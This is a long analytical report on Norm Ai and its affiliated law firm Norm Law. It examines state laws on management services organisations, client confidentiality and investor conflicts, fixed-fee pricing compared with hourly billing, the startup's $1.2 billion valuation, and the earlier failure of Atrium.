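The act's definition of an MSO includes anyone, other than a lawyer or law firm, who supplies "nonlegal business services" to a law firm, which could easily include a technology company. It is less clear whether everything Norm Ai supplies is nonlegal. Its agents compare contracts and rank the problems they find, which used to be an associate's job. Norm Ai maintains that Norm Law's attorneys provide all the legal services. The act lists revenue collected through "technology platforms" among the kinds of legal fee that a firm may not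 share, but it doesn't settle which software functions count as legal work.

Clients can sue under the act to recover the fees they paid. Rival law firms can also sue if they do enough business in Colorado and have lost revenue, or may lose it, because another firm broke the law. A rival must first notify the state's attorney general and wait 60 days to see if the state will sue. It can't win damages for itself, but it can ask the court to stop the arrangement and make the offender hand over the money to the state. If an AI-native firm takes work from traditional firms by offering lower prices, some of them will probably check its contracts for violations.

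### Illinois's law

The governor of Illinois signed Public Act 104-0801 on 7 August 2026. Summaries of it differ, and one cause is a single "and". The text of Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0801* applies "only to" two descriptions of law firm:

- a firm operating in Illinois with annual global revenue from legal services of less than $300 million; and
- a firm that regularly takes litigation for a contingent fee, which depends on the result, and has earned more than half its revenue that way in each of the past three years.

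The act may cover firms that fit either description, or only firms that fit both. Holland & Knight takes the first reading, which is plausible because each description separately mentions a lawyer or law firm. Under the second reading, the act covers only the smaller firms that rely on contingent fees.

Norm Law is about a year old and almost certainly earns less than $300 million, but Nay didn't list litigation among its work. The firm must comply with the act when it operates in Illinois if fitting either description is enough, but it is exempt if a firm must fit both.

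Summaries also disagree about flat fees. The act bars an MSO, or any other business with non-lawyer owners that is involved in a law practice, from charging a fee "directly or indirectly based on" the firm's fees, revenue or profits. Holland & Knight's map says at one point that this means any fee "paid out of a law firm's revenues". The act contains no such definition, which would cover nearly every payment a firm makes, including its electricity bill. Elsewhere the map correctly describes the ban as one on fees "based on" revenue.

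The act doesn't mention flat fees. The flat $6 million appears to be legal under its wording, although the word "indirectly" leaves some doubt. If the technology company had set the fee by taking 60% of a $10 million revenue forecast, a court might decide that the fee was based on revenue. The act expressly allows a law firm to repay a loan, provided the amount doesn't depend on the firm's financial performance.

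Illinois goes further than Colorado on control and disclosure. The outside company may not hire or fire the firm's lawyers, or set standards for their competence or productivity. A firm with an MSO must state this in its client contracts and give the main terms of the arrangement. If the act covers Norm Law and treats Norm Ai as an MSO, Illinois clients would learn at least some of the undisclosed details of the contract between the two. Each violation can cost $10,000 or three times the client's actual losses, whichever is greater. The act applies only to contracts made after it took effect.

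California's legislation so far has little to do with a law firm that handles deals and is owned by its own lawyers. AB 931, in effect since January 2026, restricts some fee sharing with ABSs in other states. AB 2305, which Holland & Knight still listed as a proposal in September, would stop private equity firms and hedge funds from interfering in litigation.

### The arguments over the new laws

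Supporters of these laws think investors have found ways around Rule 5.4. The Colorado legislature declared in the act that ABSs are increasingly used for this purpose and that "even minimal" non-lawyer ownership damages public trust. It also wanted better enforcement. According to Clark Hill's *Colorado Targets Private Equity in Law Firms* (2026), breaches of the rule were previously handled mainly through the lawyers' disciplinary system. That system can punish a lawyer but has little power over an investor, while a statute can require both to return the money.

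Trisha Rich and Leonard Brahin, two lawyers at Holland & Knight, argue against the Illinois law in *HB 5487 Passes, Ushering in New Regulation of MSOs, ABS Models* (2026). They argue that the professional rules already forbid the conduct that worries the legislature, and that legislators gave no evidence that those rules were failing. They think the law's definition of an MSO is broad enough to include nearly every supplier a law firm pays. They also object that the law exempts the largest firms, and argue that the Illinois constitution leaves the regulation of lawyers to the state's supreme court.

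Holland & Knight openly represents MSOs and their investors, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the law's text supports several of these objections. The definition is broad, and it is hard to see why a client of a $200 million firm needs protection that a client of a $400 million firm doesn't. The firm's claim that the law adds nothing useful is weaker, because a client harmed by a bad arrangement probably cares more about getting money back than about seeing the lawyer disciplined.

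Illinois and Colorado have made it riskier to misprice an MSO's services, but neither has ruled out the arrangement Norm Ai's investors would need if its contract turned out to be an MSO agreement. Even Rich and Brahin expect well-designed MSOs to survive in Illinois, and Colorado expressly permits flat fees.

### Client documents

Regulators set conditions on confidentiality as well as price. According to Holland & Knight, the Texas opinion and an older one from North Carolina forbid MSOs to see confidential client information. The New York City Bar and the D.C. Bar set the same condition for companies that handle a law firm's staffing. Norm Law has offices in both cities.

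But Norm Law's agents need that information for their client overlays, which Norm Ai helps build. If the Texas condition applied to Norm Ai word for word, Norm Law's own lawyers would have to do much of this work there themselves.

The condition probably doesn't apply so literally. Most of these opinions concern companies that run payroll or rent out staff, which don't need to read a client's loan agreement. Law firms have long given confidential documents to suppliers that do need them, such as the companies that search millions of emails for a lawsuit. The lawyers must usually supervise the supplier and take reasonable care to protect the information. Clients can also consent to the arrangement. Blackstone already gives documents to Norm Ai directly, because its in-house team uses the agents, so it would be odd if Norm Ai could not also read Blackstone's contracts as a supplier to Norm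 Law.

Consent may not be enough in Illinois. Where it applies, the act bars the outside company from having the power to "reveal, own, or determine the content of client records". Rich and Brahin point out that the ban has no exception for clients who consent, and fear that it could cover even routine litigation services. If an overlay is a client record and Norm Ai owns it, the arrangement breaks the law. Norm Ai could avoid this by leaving ownership with Norm Law or the client. According to the Bloomberg Law column, which welcomes investor-built firms, the knowledge stored in such systems belongs to the client. That would be a good rule, but Nay didn't say in his interview whether Norm Law follows it.

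Keeping clients' information apart is at least as important as who owns the firm. Suppose the lender on the warehouse loan also uses Norm Ai's agents. The fund's overlay records that the fund asks for thirty days to fix a broken promise, and perhaps also that it once accepted ten, which the lender could use in negotiations. Keeping each overlay separate from the base agent should help, but legal engineers who learn something from one client's deal may want to add it to the base agent, and somebody has to decide whether it is general knowledge or that client's secret. Traditional law firms face the same problem with what their lawyers remember, but anything added to the base agent is automatically available in every other client's deals.

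### Investors who are also clients

Several investors in Norm Ai are also clients of Norm Law, including Blackstone and, according to Nay, Coatue. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law described the law firm as being built in collaboration with Blackstone's legal team.

Under New York's Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict of interest if her clients' interests differ, or if there is a significant risk that her own financial or personal interests will affect her judgment. She can often take the work anyway if she reasonably believes she can represent every affected client competently and diligently, and each of them gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. A separate rule on business deals between lawyers and their clients requires fair terms, written advice that the client should consult another lawyer, and the client's signature. That rule would apply if Norm Law's partners sold Blackstone some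 of their own shares in Norm Ai, but not simply because Norm Ai sold Blackstone new ones. A rule of this kind would more clearly cover Fenwick, which invested in Norm Ai while representing it.

These objections have a good answer where Blackstone's own money and legal work are concerned. Rule 5.4 protects clients from investors who want something different, and here the client and the investor are the same company. Blackstone's lawyers understand the arrangement, can consent to it and can take their work to another firm at any time. Clients are also supposed to tell their lawyers what they want, and Colorado's act expressly preserves their right to do so.

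The arrangement is less good when Blackstone spends other people's money. Private funds often pay the legal costs of their own deals, so pension schemes and other investors in the fund bear those costs. Suppose, for illustration, that Blackstone owns 5% of Norm Ai, and that an extra $1 million in fees leads Norm Law to buy another $600,000 of Norm Ai's services. Blackstone's share of that revenue is $30,000. Blackstone would be foolish to overpay by $1 million of its own money to get this. But if a fund pays, its investors bear the cost, while the benefit goes to whichever part of Blackstone holds the shares. The benefit could be larger if the extra revenue raised Norm Ai's valuation. There is no evidence that Blackstone has overpaid, and federal law already requires investment advisers to disclose such conflicts to their clients.

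Norm Law's other clients have not invested in Norm Ai, and Blackstone can't consent on their behalf. Suppose a smaller property company hires Norm Law to sell a building, and Blackstone wants to buy it. Norm Law would have to consider whether it could press one of its largest clients for a higher price, and would need written consent from both sides if it took the job. Any law firm with a big client has this problem, but Blackstone also part-owns the company that supplies Norm Law's AI agents.

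Owning shares in Norm Ai doesn't entitle Blackstone to read another client's documents. A rival asset manager thinking of hiring Norm Law would still be wise to ask who at Norm Ai can open its overlay, and to have the answer written into the contract.

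## What changes when a law firm stops charging by the hour?

Most law firms that serve companies charge for their lawyers' time. Each lawyer records the hours spent on a client's work, and the firm bills the client for those hours at that lawyer's hourly rate. About 90% of legal spending still goes through standard hourly rates, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which dates the system's dominance to the 1950s. Norm Law instead agrees on a price before it starts work.

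### The billable hour

A law firm's profit on an hour of work is what the client pays minus what the lawyer costs. In New York, partners charge an average of $1,972 an hour and associates $1,214, according to invoice data in LegalReader's *Wolters Kluwer Study Reveals Stark Regional and Tier-Based Rate Contrasts* (2026). A partner can sell a limited number of hours, so the owners of a large firm make much of their money from the lawyers below them. Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) reports that associates, and partners who own no share of the firm, bring in fees well above what they cost.

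Software that saves an associate's time therefore leaves the firm with fewer hours to bill. Above the Law, a legal news site, estimated that a lawyer who charges $300 an hour and loses six to ten hours of work a week to AI would bring in $86,000 to $144,000 less each year. Some clients object that hourly rates give lawyers little reason to work quickly. The oil company Shell tries to avoid them for this reason, according to LexisNexis (2025).

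In practice the loss is often smaller. Lawyers can fill the time with other clients' work if there is enough of it. Firms also write off some of their associates' time, and Thomson Reuters found that they collect only about 86% of its value on average. If AI removes hours that the client would have refused to pay for, the firm loses nothing.

### A price agreed in advance

Norm Law usually charges by the deal or by the agreement it reviews. Nay told AI and the Future of Law that the firm and the client agree on the price beforehand, often based on what the client used to pay for the same work. The client can then call a partner as often as it likes without adding to the bill. The company calls this outcome-based pricing, which means a price for a finished piece of work, not a fee owed only if the deal succeeds.

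In-house lawyers often ask for a flat fee and then back out because they would have to justify the figure to their colleagues in the business. According to Thomson Reuters, they commonly ask for a 15% discount on the hourly rates instead. A flat fee based on old bills is much easier to justify if the lawyer can show that last year's deal cost more.

The drawback is that the old bill was hours multiplied by a rate, so if the previous firm was slow, the new price starts too high.

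### One deal under both systems

Suppose a deal takes 100 hours of lawyers' time, for which the firm charges $1,000 an hour and which costs it $400 an hour. AI then cuts the work to 40 hours and costs $4,000 per deal. One firm keeps charging by the hour, while another charges a fixed $80,000. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Hourly, before AI | Hourly, with AI | Fixed price, with AI | Fixed price, deal goes badly |
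|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 100 | 40 | 40 | 250 |
| Client pays | $100,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Lawyers cost | $40,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $100,000 |
| AI costs | none | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Firm's profit | $60,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | loss of $24,000 |

The hourly firm loses two-thirds of its profit by adopting AI. To get back to $60,000, it would have to charge $2,000 an hour, the rate Thomson Reuters gives as an example of what clients wouldn't accept for an associate. The fixed-price firm makes as much as the hourly firm did before AI, and its client pays 20% less than before.

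But that client would pay even less at the hourly firm if the firm did the work in 40 hours and kept the same rate. The bill would be $40,000, half the fixed price. So the fixed price saves the client money only compared with firms that still take 100 hours or that raise their rates to make up for billing fewer hours.

How much the hourly firm makes also depends on how busy it is. If it sells other clients the 60 hours it saved at the same rate, it makes another $36,000, for a total of $56,000, and has lost very little. If it has no other work for its associates, it still has to pay them, and it loses $4,000 on the deal.

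The last column shows a deal that takes 250 hours even with AI because something goes wrong, such as the seller not owning part of the property. The fixed-price firm loses $24,000, whereas an hourly firm with the same AI would have billed $250,000 and made $146,000. The fixed-price firm breaks even at 190 hours.

Losses like this are why Nay ruled out unpredictable work. *AI Adoption Pushes Law Firms Toward Alternative Fees* reports a similar view among leaders of large traditional firms, who consider fixed fees best suited to routine, high-volume work and poorly suited to high-stakes, one-off matters.

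The risk of a bad deal also explains why Norm Law wants large clients that commit to a lot of work. Nay reasons that long and short deals average out. If a client sends ten deals like the one above, and nine take 40 hours while one takes 250, the firm still makes $516,000. A firm that did only the 250-hour deal would lose money.

Many small clients together could provide the same average, but they could also choose which deals to send. A client could take a deal it expects to be easy to the hourly firm for $40,000, and use the fixed-price firm, at $80,000, only for deals it expects to drag on. The fixed-price firm would end up with mostly the least profitable deals. A client that commits all its deals of one type in advance can't do this, and its past deals also make the next one easier to price.

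### Whose interests the price serves

In its Series C announcement, Norm Ai claimed that its pricing gives it "a client-aligned incentive structure". It contrasted this with traditional firms, which earn more when work takes more hours, and with AI model developers, which earn more when customers use more tokens (the small pieces of text by which they measure usage).

The comparison with traditional firms is right about speed. In the example, each hour saved increases the fixed-price firm's profit by $400 and reduces the hourly firm's profit by $600.

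The comparison with AI developers is weaker. A developer that charges by usage earns more if its model uses more words than it needs to reach an answer, but the sums are small next to lawyers' fees. If usage doubled in the example, the AI bill would rise by $4,000, while ten extra hours at the hourly firm would cost the client $10,000. Even the original $4,000, or 5% of the fixed price, is high by recent standards. A Citi survey reported in Bloomberg Government's *Here Is How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay* found that law firms were spending 0.11% of their revenue on generative AI.

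Under a fixed price, either Norm Law or Norm Ai also has to bear the cost of AI usage. Thomson Reuters points out that a firm can't price its work confidently if it can't predict its AI costs. Whichever of the two pays for the tokens has a reason to choose a cheaper model or run fewer checks.

The most serious objection to fixed prices is that they reward lawyers for doing too little work. Suppose ten more hours of reading might uncover a bad clause. The hourly firm would make $6,000 by doing the reading, while the fixed-price firm would lose $4,000. Hourly billing rewards lawyers for doing too much, but clients can at least see that a bill is too high. They may not find out that a review was too short until years later, when the clause matters.

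Norm Law's best answer is repeat business. In the example, a client that sends ten ordinary deals a year is worth $600,000 in annual profit, and the firm would be foolish to risk that to save $4,000. Its partners also presumably want to protect the reputations they built over long careers elsewhere. The attorney who signs off on the work could lose her licence if it is careless, although her firm makes less money the longer she spends on each document.

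These answers are fairly convincing for a client like Blackstone, which can withhold plenty of future work, but much less so for a small company that will buy one building in ten years and can't tell a thorough review from a quick one.

A fixed price also doesn't guarantee the client any savings. Norm Ai wrote only that the benefits of AI "can" flow to the client. In the example, if Norm Law set its fixed price at the old $100,000, it would make $80,000, and the client would save nothing but might get its documents sooner. At a fixed price of $60,000, the client would save $40,000 and the firm would make $40,000. Kurt Chauviere, who leads legal AI at Blackstone, said in the announcement that Norm shares its gains with clients, but he gave no figures, and Blackstone is also an investor.

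Large clients can push the price down by asking other firms to bid, and a client that does the same kind of deal every month can renegotiate often. Thomson Reuters describes some clients who agree to a fixed fee but still ask the firm to record its hours, "just to know what we're getting". In the example, they would find that they were paying $2,000 an hour, and it would be hard to convince them that this was good value even though their bill had fallen by a fifth.

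### Fixed fees before AI

Law firms charged fixed fees long before they had AI. Fixed fees are one type of "alternative fee arrangement", a term that also covers capped fees, success fees and most other departures from standard hourly billing. These arrangements brought in an average of 16% to 17% of revenue at the 200 highest-earning US law firms in the 2020s, and the share has barely moved, according to Maloney (2026), in *These Am Law Firms Lead the Way on AFAs*. LexisNexis' *CounselLink 2026 Trends Report* (2026) gives a lower average of 8.3%, but it measures invoices that LexisNexis's customers paid for work done in 2025, not the revenue of large firms. In both cases, the share for fixed fees alone must be smaller.

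Some practices and firms differ greatly from these averages. LexisNexis found alternative fees in 27% of employment matters and 22% of intellectual property matters. Maloney reports that Kirkland & Ellis earned more than $1 billion from them in litigation last year, about 30% of its litigation revenue. At Chapman & Cutler, they bring in 55% of all revenue. The leaders of this traditional firm explain that several of its practices handle many similar transactions whose scope they can define in advance, which is very close to Norm Law's reasoning.

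Fixed fees aren't new, but Norm Law differs because it uses them for most of its work and has agents that are supposed to lower the cost of each deal. It also has no hourly business to protect, whereas a traditional firm that moves a client to fixed fees may be giving up hours it could have sold.

A survey by the consultancy LawVision, which Maloney also reports, found that only 11 of 75 firms had meaningfully changed their pricing because of AI. In a survey of large firms by the software company BigHand, 47% reported greater client demand for alternative fees, according to ABA Journal's *Firms may have to embrace changes in billing methods to succeed*. Of the 300 in-house lawyers questioned for Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), 47% thought that pricing by outcome would overtake hourly billing within three years, and 81% within five. Everlaw sells AI tools to lawyers, and its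 respondents would like lower bills, so these predictions may be partly wishful. Kris Satkunas of LexisNexis argued on a podcast by 3 Geeks and a Law Blog (2026) that the use of alternative fees has barely grown for years, though she thinks AI may finally change that.

### Have legal bills fallen?

The totals show little sign of it. In 2025 the average large US law firm raised the rates it agreed with clients by 7.3%, more than twice the rate of inflation, while its lawyers worked 1.9% more billable hours and its profit grew by 13%, according to Thomson Reuters. In the same report, Thomson Reuters forecast that demand would shrink by the middle of 2026. Instead, hours rose by 2.7% and rates by 7.0% in the year to the first quarter, according to its *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026), and both kept growing in the second. Revenue rose by 12.4% in the first half of 2026, partly because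 of record gains in billing rates, according to Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026).

Clients paid slightly less per hour on average in 2025 than in 2024, despite the higher rates. They did so by moving work to cheaper firms, many of which charged 40% less than the largest ones, so AI doesn't explain the saving.

These figures don't rule out that AI has made individual deals cheaper. Companies may be buying more legal work, which would keep total hours up even if each deal took fewer. Spending data from the software company Brightflag, reported by LegalReader, shows that the average number of people billing on a merger or acquisition fell from eight to six, and on a lawsuit from four to three. But six people could still bill as much as eight did. None of these reports gives the price of the same type of deal before and after AI, which would be the useful comparison.

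Some of the savings may never appear on a law firm's bill because clients keep the work in-house. In Everlaw's survey, 54% of the legal teams that use law firms were sending them less work because of AI. Another survey, reported in Artificial Lawyer's *Some Clients See Law Firm Spend Drop, Just As AI Embeds* (2025), found that 26% of in-house teams expected to spend less on law firms in 2026. If many of them did, increased spending by other clients more than offset the cuts.

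Large banks have begun to press law firms for lower prices. Citigroup now asks firms that bid for its work to explain how much they save with AI, and Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside work to competitive bidding and alternative fees, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves them and expects a share of the savings, HRD's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* reports. Citigroup's global head of legal told the Financial Times that he expects costs "to come down significantly per transaction", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026). At the 2026 Legalweek conference, firms asked about their savings commonly replied that they were still gathering the data, according to Thomson Reuters (2026).

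If the banks succeed, more clients will be used to paying by the deal, which will help Norm Law argue for its pricing. But the old bills from which it sets its prices will get smaller. In the example, a client whose last deal cost $40,000 at an hourly firm would have no reason to pay $80,000 for the next one.

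## What does a $1.2 billion valuation assume?

The Series C valued Norm Ai, a three-year-old company, at $1.2 billion, so the investors must expect it to grow a great deal. Norm Ai has not published its revenue, but the revenue it would need to justify that price can be estimated.

### How investors set the price

Investors in a private company negotiate a price per share, and the lead investor usually does most of the negotiating. The valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. Suppose Norm Ai had 90 million shares and sold 10 million new ones at $12 each. (The share numbers are invented.) It would raise $120 million, and its 100 million shares would be worth $1.2 billion at that price.

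In this example, the $1.2 billion is a "post-money" valuation, meaning it includes the new cash, so the $120 million buys 10% of the company. If it were a "pre-money" valuation, which excludes the new cash, the company would be worth $1.32 billion after the round, and the same $120 million would buy about 9.1%.

Norm Ai didn't specify whether the $1.2 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. SiliconANGLE's *Norm Ai nabs $120M at $1.2B valuation* (2026) reports that the funding brought the valuation to $1.2 billion, which fits post-money better. The only account that calls it post-money, *Norm Ai完成1.2亿美元C轮融资，投后估值达12亿美元，服务客户资管超30万亿* (2026) from the Chinese financial portal 金融界, carries a notice that AI generated the text. The press usually quotes post-money figures, so the investors probably bought 10%. The difference is too small to matter for the rest of the arithmetic.

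A start-up's valuation is the price of its newly sold shares multiplied by its total number of shares. It doesn't mean that anyone has offered to buy the whole company for that amount. Investors in start-ups also usually get "preferred" shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders and employees receive anything. If a buyer later paid only $300 million for Norm Ai, the Series C investors could, on ordinary terms, still recover their full $120 million. That protection makes their shares worth more than the others, so applying their price to every share overstates the company's value. The terms of Norm Ai's shares are not public.

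Prices can also change quickly once anybody can trade the shares. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, went public in 2026 and by July was trading 39.4% below its first closing price, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker*.

Khosla Ventures, a new investor, led the round, which counts in Norm Ai's favour. Existing backers have some reason to accept a high price, because it raises the value of the shares they already hold. Valuations also weren't rising for every company at this stage. The median pre-money valuation at Series C fell among the financings that the law firm Cooley handled in the second quarter, according to its *Record $85.7 Billion Invested; Up Rounds Remain Strong* (2026). But money was plentiful for the companies that investors liked best. US companies raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year, and over 81% of it went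 into deals of $100 million or more (Axios, 2026).

### Working backwards to revenue

Investors often compare companies by their "multiple", the valuation divided by annual revenue. For software companies, they commonly use annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions.

Harvey raised $550 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion and has more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). That values it at up to 39 times its recurring revenue. Its main rival is Legora, a Swedish company that also sells an AI platform to lawyers. Legora raised $550 million in October at a post-money valuation of $8.8 billion, according to Law360's *Legora Hits $8.8B Valuation In $550M Funding Round*. Its chief executive put its annual recurring revenue at more than $200 million in *We just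 raised another $550 million* (Junestrand, 2026). That values Legora at up to 44 times its recurring revenue. Thomson Reuters and RELX, two long-established publishers of legal information, trade at about 5 to 8 times revenue, according to LawFuel's *Legal AI has officially Entered Silly Money Territory* (2026).

| Multiple | Whose multiple it is | Revenue Norm Ai would need for $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
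| 44 | Legora, October 2026 | $27 million a year |
| 39 | Harvey, September 2026 | $31 million a year |
| 8 | Thomson Reuters and RELX, top of range | $150 million a year |
| 5 | Thomson Reuters and RELX, bottom of range | $240 million a year |

The required revenue varies ninefold, mostly because investors pay more for companies that are growing fast. Suppose Norm Ai has $31 million in annual revenue now and doubles it every year for three years. Its revenue would then be $248 million, and $1.2 billion would be slightly less than five times that. At that multiple, investors would only break even. To make a profit, they need either faster growth or a buyer who will pay a higher multiple in three years.

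Annual recurring revenue is also less reliable than it sounds. Palazzolo's *AI Startups' Revenue Disclosures Get Worse* argues that start-ups are reporting it less and less clearly. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying the latest month's subscription revenue by twelve, so a customer who leaves next month still counts for a full year. Legora charges by usage, so its "recurring" revenue could fall if customers have fewer deals, even if none of them cancel.

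### Software, services and the law firm's money

Software companies earn high multiples because an extra sale costs them little. Once Norm Ai has built an agent for the SEC's marketing rule, it pays only to set up and run that agent for each additional investment adviser, while a law firm needs more lawyers' time for each new deal. Software subscriptions also continue until the customer cancels, whereas a law firm has to win its next deal, and its partners can leave and take their clients.

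Norm Ai sells both software and services. Stanford CodeX's *Norm AI* lists its revenue model as subscription, but the entry is well out of date, since it gives total funding as $86 million. The company now also earns money from consulting. Even its software needs a lot of people. At the salaries it advertised, its 50 legal engineers would cost roughly $9 million to $11 million a year, about a third of its revenue if it earns $31 million. Legora has the same problem on a larger scale, with more than 150 legal engineers and more lawyers than software engineers, and investors still valued it like a software company.

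The law firm is harder to value. In the earlier pricing example, the fixed-price firm kept $60,000 of an $80,000 fee, a 75% margin that would be respectable for a software company. If Norm Law has margins like that, there is a good argument for valuing its work more like software than like an ordinary law practice.

However, Norm Ai's investors benefit only from what Norm Law pays Norm Ai, and Norm Law's partners keep what is left. Under Rule 5.4, that payment can't be a share of the firm's legal fees.

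In 2025, Blackstone paid Kirkland & Ellis, the world's highest-earning law firm, $87.8 million for legal work. If Norm Law won all of that work and charged 20% less, it would collect about $70 million a year. If it then paid Norm Ai a flat $28 million a year, only that $28 million would count as Norm Ai's revenue. At Harvey's multiple, that revenue would support a valuation of about $1.1 billion. At a multiple of five, it would support $140 million. So even winning all of this work would justify the Series C price only if investors valued Norm Law's payments like software subscriptions.

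### How much money is going into legal AI

Norm Ai's round was small compared with those of its best-known competitors. Harvey raised $200 million in March, and Legora raised $600 million in its previous round, according to LawSites' *Norm Ai Hits Unicorn Status With $120M Series C* (2026). Together the two have raised $1.9 billion in 2026, about 16 times as much as Norm Ai.

Sources disagree on how much funding the market has raised, and their totals cover all legal technology, not only AI. The data company PitchBook counted $2.3 billion in the first half of 2026, less than the $2.5 billion it counted in the last three months of 2025 (Axios, 2026). But Artificial Lawyer's *Legal Tech Raised $2.3B in Q1 ’26, But 3 Companies Dominate* (2026), using data from Legal Complex, gives $2.34 billion for the first quarter alone. That figure includes $720 million of debt taken on by Relativity, which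 sells software for searching evidence in lawsuits. Without the debt, the total is $1.62 billion, fairly close to the $1.42 billion in Legaltech Hub's *Legal Tech Funding*.

Law360's *Legal Tech Investors Are Moving Beyond AI Research* puts third-quarter funding at more than $1 billion. Adding PitchBook's first-half figure and Legora's October round brings the total to a little under $4 billion, though this is very rough because it combines different counts. Harvey and Legora raised about half of it. Most legal start-ups raise far less, and the median round in Legal Complex's sample was $1 million.

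### Why the price could be reasonable

Optimists point out that clients spend far more on lawyers than lawyers spend on software. Junestrand describes legal work as roughly a trillion-dollar industry in which only about 4% goes on software, which leaves about $960 billion for everything else. Harvey and Legora mostly sell software, while Norm Law can compete for legal fees.

This is a fair point, but Norm Law can't compete for most of the $960 billion because it doesn't appear to handle litigation and works mainly for US financial institutions. If AI makes legal work cheaper, the market could also shrink in dollars unless clients buy more. Junestrand thinks they will, because there has always been more legal work than lawyers could do. He could well be right, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

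The best evidence for the valuation is how quickly lawyers have started paying for AI. Legora's annual recurring revenue grew by about 50% in the second quarter, to around $150 million, LawFuel reports, and had passed $200 million by October. Harvey's customers include 80% of the 100 largest law firms. But this is evidence of demand for software, and much weaker evidence that clients will hand their deals to a new law firm. Investors also value another hybrid highly. Manifest OS, which also wants to replace hourly billing, was valued at $750 million in its Series A, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Legal Firm Manifest OS Raises Funds at $750 Million Value* (2026).

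In the Series C announcement, Samir Kaul of Khosla Ventures argued that trust is the hardest thing to earn in this market and that the most demanding buyers already rely on Norm Ai. If he is right, a rival with equally good agents might still need years to win the same clients.

### Why it could be too high

Investors may be paying too much for legal AI. *Harvey hits $15.5bn valuation in largest fundraising round yet* (Lewallen, 2026) reports that Legora's valuation rose almost fivefold in a year, from $1.8 billion, and Harvey's tripled from $5 billion. Investors have shown some signs of restraint. In August the Financial Times reported that Legora was in talks at a valuation of more than $10 billion, at least 67 times its revenue at the time. Two months later, with higher revenue, it settled for $8.8 billion. If Norm Ai's valuation-to-revenue multiple also fell by about a third, its revenue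 would have to grow by half for its valuation to stay the same.

Large law firms are also building their own tools. Kirkland & Ellis plans to spend $500 million on an AI platform, almost twice what Norm Ai has raised in total. The firm's revenue was $10.6 billion last year, according to Legal IT Insider's *Kirkland & Ellis has form for building its own technology*, so it can pay for the platform with less than 5% of one year's revenue. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, calls the plan a conservative bet. The Global Legal Post's *Kirkland to invest $500m building own AI platform* reports that Kirkland is using information from 250 of its lawyers to develop the platform, and that the outside companies helping can't sell the result to anyone else.

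Artificial Lawyer expected Norm Ai's cash to help it build things that many larger traditional firms would struggle to match. That may be true of most firms, but not of the one that does much of Blackstone's work. Fried Frank, another traditional firm, is building tools for its private funds clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age*. Private funds are also one of Norm Law's main practices. Both traditional firms have decades of past deals to build from, while Norm Law has about one year. But good tools can reduce the traditional firms' revenue where they still bill by the hour.

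Smaller competitors may not need much money. Law360's *Legal Tech Funding Soars As AI Upstarts Take Over* reports, for example, that the European offices of DLA Piper, one of the world's largest law firms, chose NewCode.ai when it had raised no outside funding.

The AI developers could do Norm Ai the most damage. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft each launched a product for legal work between May and October 2026. Microsoft's product can compare a contract with a company's playbook and suggest changes inside Word, where lawyers already work. This is close to what Norm Ai's agent did with the warehouse loan, and a company that already pays for Microsoft Copilot gets it without hiring anyone new. Norm Ai also depends on outside AI models, so it may well be buying from a company that now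 competes with it.

These products are still unproven. About 1,800 people tried Microsoft's contract tool in its first six months and kept roughly seven in ten of its suggested edits, but Microsoft released no results from an independent legal benchmark. The developers also rely on specialists for some of the work, and Harvey and Legora supply plugins for Microsoft's product.

None of the four developers offers to act as a client's law firm, so Norm Law is fairly well protected from them. Norm Ai's software for in-house teams is much more exposed, because those teams could build similar checks with a general product. That exposure is awkward for the Series C investors, because the software is the part of the business that best justifies a high multiple. They can't own the law firm, which is the part hardest for the AI developers to copy.

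## How have other technology companies with law firms fared?

In 2017, Atrium, a San Francisco technology company with famous investors, paired itself with a legally separate law firm in a structure very similar to Norm Ai's. The technology company closed after three years. Several newer companies now combine software with legal services using much better AI than Atrium had, though most of them do simpler work than Norm Law.

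### Atrium

Justin Kan started Atrium with Augie Rakow, a former partner at the law firm Orrick. Kan had already founded Twitch, a video-streaming site that Amazon bought for $970 million. The lawyers practised at the Atrium law firm, while a company called Atrium LTS wrote the software and ran everything else, including the marketing, according to LawNext (2020). Investors put in $10 million at the launch. A year later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a second round of $65 million.

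Atrium's clients were start-ups, and much of its work was drafting documents for venture capital investments. It had more than 450 clients and sold memberships, according to Global Legal Post's *'Don't build a services company'*. For $500 a month, a start-up got software for simple legal tasks and unlimited first consultations on new matters. A deluxe membership cost $1,500 a month. Even if all 450 clients had bought deluxe memberships, they would have brought in only $8.1 million a year. Atrium presumably charged extra for the rest of its legal work, but it also had a large staff to pay, and Kan eventually laid off 180 people.

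In January 2020 Kan let most of the lawyers go and tried to turn Atrium into a network of professional advisers for start-up founders. In March he shut the technology company, laid off the last 100 or so employees and returned some of the investors' money. The law firm kept its core clients and carried on with about five people. Michel Narganes, one of its two remaining partners, said in Bloomberg Law's *Atrium Law to Continue as Small Firm After Tech Business Closes* (2020) that the investors no longer believed the technology side could make a profit. She and the other partner had joined only weeks earlier and had soon separated their practice from the technology business.

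Atrium LTS, the company investors could own, failed, while the law firm they couldn't own kept going. Norm Law would find it much harder to carry on without Norm Ai's agents. Norm Ai is better protected than Atrium LTS was because it had its own compliance customers before Norm Law existed.

### Which of Atrium's problems does AI solve?

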